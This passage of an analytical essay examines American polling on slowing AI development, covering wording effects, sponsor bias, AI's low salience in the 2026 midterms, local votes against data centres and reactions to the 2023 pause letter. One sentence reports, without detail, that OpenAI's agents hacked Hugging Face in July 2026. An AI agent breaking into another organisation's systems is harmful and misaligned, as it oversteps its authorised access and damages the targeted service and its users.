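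About one adult in twenty reported warm feelings towards something that probably doesn't exist. Noise of this kind distorts small percentages proportionally much more than large ones. In the polls on pace, the share who want AI to go faster is often between 1% and 12%, and a good part of that could be people clicking at random or answering as a joke. AI Impacts raised the same concern about surveys that ask whether AI is already smarter than humans, citing "Lizardman's Constant", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for the few per cent who will give a pollster almost any answer. Ratios such as "nine to one" are therefore fragile. If four of AIPI's eight points for speeding up were noise, the true ratio would be eighteen to one.

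Public First asked people to pick the most important potential benefits of advanced AI, but its results table lists harms. In that table, 29% chose "increasing unemployment" and 17% chose an AI that tries to take over or destroy human civilisation. Either Public First printed the wrong labels or it showed people the wrong list. If it showed them the wrong list, only 14% rejected all the options and 25% said they didn't know, while most of the others named a harm as a benefit.

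In Public First's question on pace, people without a degree were about twice as likely as graduates to answer "don't know" (20% to 9%), and women were more likely to do so than men (20% to 12%). If a pollster removes that answer, the people who would have given it have to pick another one without having a view. How much they add to the majority then depends heavily on which remaining answer sounds safer to someone who hasn't thought about the subject, and that is usually "slow down".

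Wording affects answers to numerical questions even more. Public First offered six levels of risk that AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. A few months later Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median was 15%. AI Impacts reasonably argued that real opinions, "insofar as they exist", must be well below 15%, since people rated several other dangers as greater. Someone with no figure in mind will look for clues in the options, and a list that includes several very small numbers makes a small number seem normal.

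Repeated questions about the pace of AI and AI policy have produced steady results, which is somewhat reassuring but less so than it might seem. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked likely voters in March and September 2023 about a dedicated federal agency for AI, and both times 62% were in favour and 27% against. YouGov's later readings on a six-month pause were 58%, 56% and 58%. A steady total shows that a question works consistently, but it doesn't prove that people had made up their minds beforehand, because people who make up their answers from the wording will also produce the same total whenever they see the same wording.

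### Arguments on one side or both

Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of mentioning the opposing view in a question. Adding only "or do you oppose this?" made little difference, but adding a reason to oppose the proposal often lowered support by several points, because it gave some people a reason they had not thought of.

YouGov's first poll on a six-month pause, which had a one-sided introduction, found more support than any of its later polls on the question. Polls on the pace of AI that gave a reason for speed found a narrower lead for the slow side than the plainest polls did. Data for Progress gave likely voters an argument for slowing AI and an argument against it, and 56% agreed with the first and 35% with the second, which is the highest share for the fast side in any of these polls.

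Verasight's question also gave both sides, with some people wanting AI sped up because it would make lives better and economies richer, and others wanting it slowed because of safety risks and disruption to workers' livelihoods. Among respondents who didn't choose the midpoint of its scale, 66% leaned towards slowing. In the Data for Progress poll, 62% of the people who took a side wanted AI slowed. The corresponding figures were 95% for the AIMS survey and at least 86% for AIPI's main question, neither of which included an argument for speed.

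AIPI's "slowly and deliberately" question is an exception. Voters read brief arguments before answering it, and the slow option did better (82% to 8%) than in AIPI's plainer question. The word "deliberately" may have helped, because most people favor deliberation and the answer could attract some who had no objection to the current speed.

None of these comparisons is a split-ballot experiment. Data for Progress and AIPI questioned different voters in different months, and their questions differed in several ways, so nobody can say how much of the narrower lead came from the argument for speed. A proper test would randomly assign people to a plain question or to the same question with one drawback of delay added, such as a later cancer treatment or a Chinese company taking the lead. The difference between the groups would measure how much support each drawback removes. For now, the narrower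 leads suggest that 20 or 30 points of the lead for slowing down among decided people could depend on leaving the argument for speed out of the question.

### Trade-off questions

Several pollsters have tried to include the drawbacks in the answer options, usually with no middle option. The table lists the answers they offered and the percentage who chose each.

| Poll | Answer on the cautious side | Answer on the fast side |
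|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, April 2023 | The bigger risk is "unchecked development of AI": 75 | The bigger risk is government regulation slowing AI down: 21 |
| AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, September 2023 | The risks outweigh the benefits, so err on the side of caution: 71 | Too much caution would be a mistake: 29 |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Develop AI slowly and get it right first time, even if that delays breakthroughs: 77 | Develop it quickly to speed breakthroughs, even at the price of mistakes: 23 |
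| Balara, for Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, to manage potential risks: 80 | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China: 20 |

The results are very close, but the cautious answer is easy to choose for a different reason each time. "Unchecked" is a criticism, so Ipsos' respondents were choosing between an option that sounds reckless and one that sounds bureaucratic. The question was also about which risk is bigger, so a person could answer "unchecked development" and still think both risks are small.

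AIPI's cautious answer combined two opinions, so someone who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks but still wanted caution had no accurate answer to choose. Because the two figures add up to 100%, the result shows nobody as undecided.

Axios' *Americans to business* reported the Axios Harris result as evidence that the public would be happy to "hit the brakes". The poll did mention a downside, delayed "breakthroughs", and most people accepted it. But "breakthroughs" is vague, and anyone would want a product's makers to "get it right the first time". Respondents might have thought about it longer if the delay had been to a medicine they needed. Medical research, where Annenberg found Americans hopeful about AI, would be the hardest test of whether people accept the delays that come with slowing down.

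Fox News gave the fast side the argument that American politicians use most, and 80% still preferred the careful approach. This is the most impressive of the four results, and an opt-in panel can't explain it, because the pollsters drew 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm directed the survey together. The word "careful" weakens the result, though. The headline on Balara's article says that voters want to "go slow", but the article describes a choice between care and rapid advancement. A voter who thinks that American companies can be both careful and quick would probably have picked "careful".

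Wording also changes which groups look cautious. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers wanted AI developed slowly, compared with 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely to choose the careful approach than voters aged 65 and over. In Pew's plain question about pace, age made almost no difference. One likely explanation is that older people particularly dislike both mistakes and falling behind China, so their answers depend on which one the pollster mentions.

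Wording also affects the gap between the parties. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the careful approach in the Fox News poll. An earlier AIPI poll, in July 2024, also asked people to choose between caution and being the first country to get extremely powerful AI, and Public Citizen reports that 75% of each party chose caution. AIPI described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. That gave Republicans a national-security reason to choose it, while the Fox News question presented national rivalry only as a reason for speed.

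### Who paid for the poll

AI Impacts attaches warnings to many of the polls in its list. It notes that AIPI, Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may have agendas, and that the last two may decide whether to publish a survey after seeing the results. This bias is hard to detect from outside. If a group runs five polls and publishes only the three that help its case, the published figures can all be accurate and still give a misleading overall picture.

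The best way to check a sponsor's influence is to compare results from several pollsters who asked a question in the same words. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Three organisations polled Americans on it within about two months.

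| Pollster | Dates | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Early June 2023 | 59 | 26 |
| YouGov, for itself | Early June 2023 | 55 | 18 |
| YouGov, for AIPI | July 2023 | 70 | 11 |

AIPI's result was 15 points higher than YouGov's own, although YouGov carried out both surveys. AIPI questioned voters and YouGov questioned adults in general, and six weeks passed between the two. The other questions in AIPI's survey may also have contributed. They covered catastrophe, hacking and the threat to the human race, and a voter who has just considered several dangers is in a receptive mood for a statement about extinction. A sponsor can therefore influence the result without altering a word of the question. (Rethink Priorities also asked people whether they supported the statement instead of whether they agreed with it, and got 58%, so that choice of verb made no real difference.)

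On other subjects, AIPI's results are no more favourable to restraint than anyone else's. AIPI found about as much support for a legally enforced pause as Rethink Priorities found for the pause it described, and less support for a federal agency than Data for Progress did. Its 71% for caution was lower than the results from Axios Harris and Fox News, neither of which campaigns to slow AI down. Sponsors also do not always get the results they might want. Gallup's question on safety rules and speed did not lean towards speed, although its co-sponsor was a think tank concerned with American competitiveness.

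Sponsors have more freedom in how they announce a poll's results than in how they word its questions. The AI Policy Institute announced in December 2023 that Americans supported the European Union's AI Act "by nearly a 4:1 margin". Fewer than half of the people it polled supported the act, because so many had no view. A ratio that counts only people who took a side is a legitimate way to show which way opinion leans, but it can make opinion look settled on a subject that many people know nothing about.

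Public Citizen introduced its collection of polls by writing that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". The polls it lists show large majorities for regulating AI and for going slowly, which is different from opposing its development. The list also includes the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey, in which 17% of respondents thought expert-level AI should never be developed.

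## How much the issue matters to voters

In the same memo, published in April 2026, Public Citizen warned that any legislator who sides with the AI industry is "on the wrong side of public opinion". Part of its evidence was a poll AIPI had run more than two years earlier, in January 2024, in which 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate in their district who supports regulating AI because the risks are so large. After the November 2026 midterms, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

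Both figures can be right. AIPI asked which position people liked in a candidate, and Cygnal asked what had decided their vote.

### Three ways of measuring importance

Every month Gallup phones a random sample of adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question doesn't list any issues, so it is a better test of salience than one that does. In July 2026, 28% of the 1,200 respondents named the government or poor leadership, 12% named immigration, and 11% each named the economy in general and the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). Respondents could name more than one problem, so the answers add up to 133%.

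Gallup's open question misses issues that people care about but don't consider the most important. In July, less than half of one per cent of respondents named gun control, but few politicians would conclude that guns don't affect anyone's vote. The result also depends on how Gallup sorts the answers. It has no category for AI, so it could count "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment or technology.

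Pollsters can instead read out a list and ask people to rate each issue. This picks up people's second and third concerns, but it also reminds them of subjects they had forgotten and lets them call everything important. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), the shares of registered voters who called each of 16 issues "very important" to their vote add up to 823%, so the average voter gave that rating to about eight of them.

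A forced trade makes people give something up, for example by picking one issue from a list, choosing between two candidates, or saying whether they would still support a proposal if it raised their bills. This comes closest to what a voter does in a polling booth, but the pollster decides what the issue is weighed against. AIPI's candidate question, as Public Citizen describes it, included no competing issue, so a respondent could favour regulation without losing a tax cut or voting against her party.

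### AI's place on each measure

The closest category to AI in Gallup's list of most important problems is "advancement of computers/technology". Between January and July 2026 it reached 1% once, in April, and was below half of one per cent in the other six months, which in July meant fewer than six people out of 1,200. Some worries about AI might be counted in other categories, but not many. In July 1% named unemployment and 4% gave non-economic answers that fitted none of Gallup's headings, so even if all of these people had AI in mind, the total would be only about 5%. In the running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the technology category never exceeds 1% between March and September.

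AI scores much higher when voters rate each issue on a list. In October 2026, 44% of registered voters told Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote. That put it 11th of 16 issues, about level with gun policy (45%) and the size of the federal government (43%) and far behind the economy (84%). The figure was 54% among voters backing Democratic candidates and 34% among those backing Republicans. That 20-point gap is nearly as wide as the one AP-NORC found two weeks earlier on whether AI is developing too quickly.

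AI's rank also depends on what else is on the list. Public Citizen reports that when YouGov asked about 40 industries in September 2024, more Americans wanted increased regulation of AI than of any other industry. The share was 72%, up 15 points in a year. But a list of industries leaves out issues like inflation and immigration, and AI ranked near the bottom of the global risks that GovAI asked about in 2018.

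| Kind of question | Source and date | AI's standing | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Gallup, January–July 2026 | 1% or less, counting all answers about technology | Government or poor leadership: 26% to 32% |
| Rated list | Pew Research Center, October 2026 | 44% "very important" | Economy: 84% |
| Reasons for a vote | Mills, on Cygnal's poll, November 2026 | 1%, in last place | |
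| Preferred candidate | Public Citizen, on AIPI's poll, January 2024 | 76% prefer one who supports regulating AI | Nothing else at stake |

It is hard to show that AI became more important to voters during 2026. Answers to the open question showed no rise. Pew reported how the importance of several issues had changed since the 2022 midterms but gave no earlier figure for AI, so its 44% can't show a trend. Other measures did rise, including the share of voters who were very worried about AI in Fox News polls and opposition to nearby data centres in Annenberg's surveys, but people can become more worried about AI and still worry more about other things, such as rent.

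### Why a large majority can move few votes

Suppose that a share *s* of voters decide how to vote because of AI, and that a share *p* of those people favour the more popular position. A candidate who takes that position against an opponent who doesn't gains a lead of

lead = *s* × (2*p* − 1)

from the issue. With Cygnal's 1% for *s* and AIPI's 76% for *p*, the lead is 0.01 × 0.52, or about half a percentage point. The true figure would be smaller still, since some of these voters would have chosen the same candidate anyway. If every one of them favoured regulation, the lead would rise only to one point. If 10% of voters decided on the issue, the lead would be more than five points with no change in opinion at all.

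The formula assumes that both sides care equally. Imagine 1,000 voters, of whom 760 want AI regulated and 240 don't. If 1% of the first group and 5% of the second choose a candidate based on the issue, a candidate who supports regulation gains about 8 votes and loses 12, even though 76% of voters agree with that position.

Nothing in the polls suggests that ordinary opponents of AI regulation feel this strongly. Companies and investors do, though, and they can spend money as well as vote. Most polls on slowing AI count how many people are on each side but don't measure how many would act on their view, which the example shows can matter.

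### How firmly people hold their views

In the discussion under Grace's 2022 essay, one participant asked for proper polls that included counterarguments, because apparent majority support for an expensive programme can collapse when the pollster mentions the taxes needed to pay for it. A pollster from Rethink Priorities replied that many such issues have low salience, so people tend not to have existing opinions and "generate an opinion on the spot". The organisation had seen similar wording effects in its polls on farm animals.

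The warning still seems right for specific policies such as the European Union's AI Act, on which 39% of AIPI's respondents had no view. It fits general attitudes less well, at least by 2026, because Annenberg found that people's answers about AI's effect on the country were stable.

People can hold a stable opinion without feeling strongly about it. In the YouGov survey in which 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a great deal, while 33% expected some impact, 26% a little and 12% none. At least 46% of Americans therefore thought AI was moving too fast without expecting it to affect their own lives a great deal. This is what we would expect if people support slowing AI down but vote on other issues.

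Opinion on local data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, is more intense. In Pew's October survey, 43% of registered voters said they disliked "a lot" political leaders who support building data centres nearby, 18% disliked such leaders a little, and only 3% liked them a lot. Like AIPI's candidate question, Pew's gave no other information about the politician, but it did distinguish strong feelings from weak ones.

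### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and journalists disagreed about how much AI had to do with it. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, reported that Gina Hinojosa in Texas, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin had used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. They also reported that Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado, had made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign.

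In the 2026 exit polls, over half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, but data centres were not the top issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and about nine in ten named government corruption, with a similar share naming the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, CBS News (2026) reported on election night. In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters, most also chose the economy or the state of democracy, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

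CBS also found that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. This does not prove that the issue helped Democrats, because most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. For them, the issue evidently did not outweigh party. Among Democrats, it is difficult to separate opposition to data centres from their other reasons for voting as they did.

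Voters also had other reasons to back Democrats. President Trump's approval stood at 38% in the early exit polls, and most voters said inflation had caused their family hardship. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Democrats even took a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points two years before. A Democrat who campaigned against data centres and won might therefore have won without mentioning them. Testing this would require comparing her result with those of similar Democrats who didn't raise the subject.

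Buchanan's 1% probably understates AI's part in the result. A voter who blamed a data centre for her electricity bill could reasonably have told Cygnal that the cost of living drove her vote. An analyst at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, had predicted something like this in March in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). He expected AI to be "background music", making people more anxious about power bills and jobs without dominating the campaign. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, had a similar impression. In the webinar Mills reported on, he said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control.

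Such anger can affect policy even if it doesn't decide votes. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Alex Bores' race came closer to a vote on AI safety than the others. As a New York legislator he had written the state's AI safety law, and he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a funding network backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others who want light regulation, made him its first target. In November 2025 the attack seemed to be helping him, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that the network had "missed". Bores lost in June 2026. By then Leading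 the Future had contributed $8 million to defeating him, and Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, had spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). (This Public First is partly funded by the AI company Anthropic and is not the British polling company of the same name.) One crowded primary with a well-funded campaign on each side is weak evidence of how voters elsewhere would treat a candidate like him.

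The two networks' overall records are even weaker evidence of how much voters care about AI. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and had little record on AI, so its success rate mostly reflects which candidates it chose. The candidates it backed also did not always agree with its funders. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

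### Data centres and nearby costs

In the *Economist*/YouGov poll at the start of June 2026, 60% of Americans opposed building data centres in their community and 24% supported it, while 48% thought new data centres were bad for the country. So at least 12% opposed one nearby without thinking them bad for the country, probably because they expected it to harm them or their town.

In February, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

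A commenter on Grace's essay had predicted this kind of collapse in support for expensive programmes, but here the cost weakens support for AI rather than for restraint. Cost could also weaken support for a slowdown. The questions on pace compared earlier mention delayed breakthroughs or competition from China, but none says how much a household would have to pay. If slowing AI meant smaller pensions because technology shares had fallen, some people who now want a slowdown might change their minds as quickly as Politico's respondents did.

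Opinion on data centres was also less settled at the start of 2026 than the later votes might suggest. Politico found 28% opposed, while Annenberg found 49% at about the same time. Gaps like this often appear when people are hearing about a subject for the first time. By June, YouGov found 60% opposed and Annenberg 61%, so the polls were closer together and opposition was higher.

Some voters had already acted. In November 2025, Democrats in Georgia unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates the state's electricity companies. Monthly bills from the main supplier had risen six times in two years, to an average of $175, and one of the winners accused the commission of "rubber-stamping" the increases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, became the first in the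 country to adopt a measure limiting data centres, Pluribus News' *Data center opposition spurs local ballot measures* reported. Two months later, more than 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban, according to an unofficial count in Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*. Residents there had complained about noise, air pollution and electricity rates.

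Opponents of data centre development won 40 of the 41 local contests in November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same webinar that Democratic and Republican areas had voted much alike. But the parties differ in their views of politicians. In Pew's survey, 75% of Democratic voters disliked leaders who support local data centres, compared with 44% of Republican voters. Another 42% of Republican voters neither liked nor disliked leaders for it.

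The score of 40 to 1 is weaker evidence of national opinion than it looks, because towns hold such votes where a project has already made people angry. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The Cato Institute favours free markets and opposes a national ban, but its point about the count is fair. Mamo also warned against reading a national mandate into these votes, because some places want the investment.

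Many of those voters may not have been thinking about the speed of AI development. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When told that data centres help run satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well enough. Views of AI do matter. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good oppose a local data centre, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. But when a town refuses a data centre, the company just looks for another site. Google, for instance, has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

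A commenter on Grace's essay had made the related argument that people who worry about privacy will demand privacy laws, and that a limit on the size of AI models would not address their complaint. Opponents of data centres are unusual because their demands would also limit AI developers, who need a great deal of computing power to train large models. If enough towns refused data centres, development would slow whatever the voters' reasons. But a company could win over many of these towns by paying for its own electricity, as several Democratic candidates asked companies to do in 2025.

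### What can happen without mass pressure

Giving an issue low priority at the polls seriously weakens a movement that hopes to win elections on it, but most laws do not depend on such victories. Legislators in New York, California and Colorado have passed major AI laws even though hardly anyone names AI as the country's main problem. If most voters mildly approve and few are paying attention, a legislator who cares about a subject can take it up at little risk.

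Commenters on Grace's essay disagreed about how far public concern could slow AI. One thought the public seemed to fear AI less than climate change or nuclear war, and noted that fossil fuel production and nuclear arsenals continue regardless. Another answered that opposition to genetically modified crops had also been weaker than concern about climate change, yet governments had slowed the crops down. This commenter suggested that fossil fuels were harder to restrict because they run through the whole economy, while modified crops were new and governments could restrict them without large immediate costs. In 2022 AI looked more like the crops than like fossil fuels. The resemblance is weaker now that 44% of American adults have used ChatGPT, so the comparison becomes less encouraging for campaigners each year.

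The issue's low priority for voters also helps organised opponents of a slowdown. Leading the Future gets most of its money from a handful of donors, and before the election it had paid for advertising and messages in 36 House and Senate races. A campaign-finance lawyer quoted in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) said this was "absolutely working". The results were more mixed, but an industry that wants no new law has the easier task, because a bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

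However, a former adviser to President Biden told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear opposing voters more than they feared the industry's spending. That may be true even if AI decided few votes, since a politician who sees that 61% of voters dislike leaders who back a local data centre is unlikely to wait for proof that the issue would decide their votes. Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, though Mamo, who noticed the change, had not seen their private polling.

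Voters' priorities can also change quickly. In Gallup's open question, the share of respondents naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 5% in March and 8% in April, after the United States attacked Iran, then fell to 3% by July. Sotala and Yampolskiy's "AGI Sputnik" would need to have a similar effect on concern about AI, and a campaign would have only a few months to use it. The most obvious candidate so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but Gallup's technology category stayed at 1% or below over the next two months.

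## How calls for restraint were received in practice

Pollsters have often asked Americans how fast AI should be developed, but rarely what they think of the people who want to slow it. The responses of reporters, officials and AI researchers to public calls for restraint are better evidence of how those people are viewed.

### The pause letter and the shutdown article

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause. Days later, Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argued that six months was far too little and called for a shutdown.

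On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the letter. The official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), shows that she answered soberly. She pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles, and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then told her that an expert thought "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed.

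Some of the press treated the exchange between Peter Doocy and Karine Jean-Pierre as comedy. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* described a "looming robot apocalypse", and the Independent mentioned the laughter in its headline for Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (2023). People were laughing partly at Doocy's delivery, which Jean-Pierre called "quite something", and nobody had laughed at the letter a minute earlier. She added that the administration was taking the subject "very seriously".

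Critics argued against the letter, often scornfully. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who thought it "awful innovation policy" for governments to pause technologies they don't understand. His objection resembles Yudkowsky's earlier distrust of Congress, though Ng was defending the developers. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* reported that Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, both called a pause premature in an online discussion. Ng thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away, and LeCun compared the pause to "inventing the seat-belt before the car". Others complained that the letter was vague or impractical. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, responded to talk of pulling the plug by saying she wasn't sure "there is a single plug".

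More surprising hostility came from people who had been criticising AI companies for years. The open letter calling for an AI pause cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. DP Tribune's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify artificial media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for AI pause shines light on fierce debate*, Bender said the harms had never been about "too powerful AI" and came from the concentration of power in people's hands. The Mail & Guardian's *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023) reported similar criticism. Gebru and her co-authors thought the letter exaggerated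 the technology's power, whereas enthusiasts in the 2000s had mocked advocates of restraint for hating technology.

The organisers also made the letter easy to attack. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that several signatures were fake, including those of LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping, and that the Musk Foundation was the Institute's largest listed donor. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, so people could suspect him of wanting to hold back a rival. These problems embarrassed this campaign, but they are weak evidence of how people would treat a better-run one.

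Joy was called a Luddite in 2000, and so were people who later warned about AI in particular. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by industry, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who feared an AI apocalypse, and its president criticised Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking by name. Seven years later Musk signed the pause letter. Daniel Castro, who ran a centre at the same foundation, responded to the letter by saying in Axios' article that "Skynet is not on the horizon", a reference to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

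The letter had many respectable supporters too. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of why experts signed, says that the Institute had gathered signatures from "hundreds of top researchers and industry participants" weeks before publication. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed it. VentureBeat reported that Gary Marcus, who doubts many claims made for today's AI, backed the letter though he was "still a skeptic". So Byrnes's prediction that AI researchers would treat advocates of restraint as enemies and weirdos was right about some researchers in 2023 but not others, including leading ones who asked for restraint themselves.

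The laughter didn't visibly reduce public support for the letter. Four days after the briefing, YouGov found that 69% of adults supported a six-month pause. However, the poll asked about the letter, whereas people at the briefing had laughed at Yudkowsky.

### What happens to people who hear the warning

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how warnings about AI affect people's fears. They were run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about harms that AI already causes, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how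 likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Five headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, which is only about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of comparisons the researchers made.

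The experiments also tested a common complaint against the campaigners, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" for this reason. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and also cites a *Washington Post* article whose sources said doomsday claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of the distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a result just short of statistical significance after correction, but the drop did not reappear in the third. Whatever they had read, participants considered present harms more likely than an existential catastrophe.

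Other studies have found larger changes, but with weaker designs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of attendees before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, even though the event included a two-sided conversation. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20% lowered it, though that may be only a few people. The audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, so the result is a poor guide to how other Americans would react.

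*AI X-Risk in the News* describes a similar before-and-after test of media items, in which median concern rose by more than 2.5 points out of ten after people saw one from *The Economist*. People who answer the same question before and after reading a frightening article can guess which way their answer is expected to move. The results also depend on who takes part. In a discussion of *Paper Summary*, an account of Alexia Georgiadis's earlier research on American and Dutch audiences, one commenter warned that people recruited through the survey site Prolific were unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Biden over Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also recruited through Prolific, but balanced their samples for ideology.

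Warnings of extinction do badly at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, October 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked the theme fourth out of six.

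The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether warnings of extinction put people off or merely interested them less than the alternatives. Participants also only judged which message was compelling, and didn't have to sign or attend anything. But the researchers had no obvious reason to want this result. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they had to conclude that most people are unlike them.

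The advice to campaign on jobs and children is a problem for anyone who wants AI development itself slowed. A mother moved by a message about chatbots and suicide will probably ask her representative for rules on chatbots. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

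Real events may raise awareness of AI risk more than slogans do. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on existential risks, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* found a share of 24% among about 300 people recruited through Prolific. By 2026 the share had reached 34%, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, whose author suspects that the year's AI incidents and the press coverage of them were responsible. A sample of 300 gives a margin of error of about five points, so the ten-point rise is probably real if the later survey was of similar size.

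None of this research settles whether people like or trust the advocates. Hoes and Gilardi varied what the headlines said but not who gave the warning, and the Harvard surveys asked about risk, confidence and priorities but not about the speakers. A test of this would attribute the same appeal to a protest group, a professor or the head of an AI company, then ask participants what they thought of the source.

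### AI developers ask for a brake

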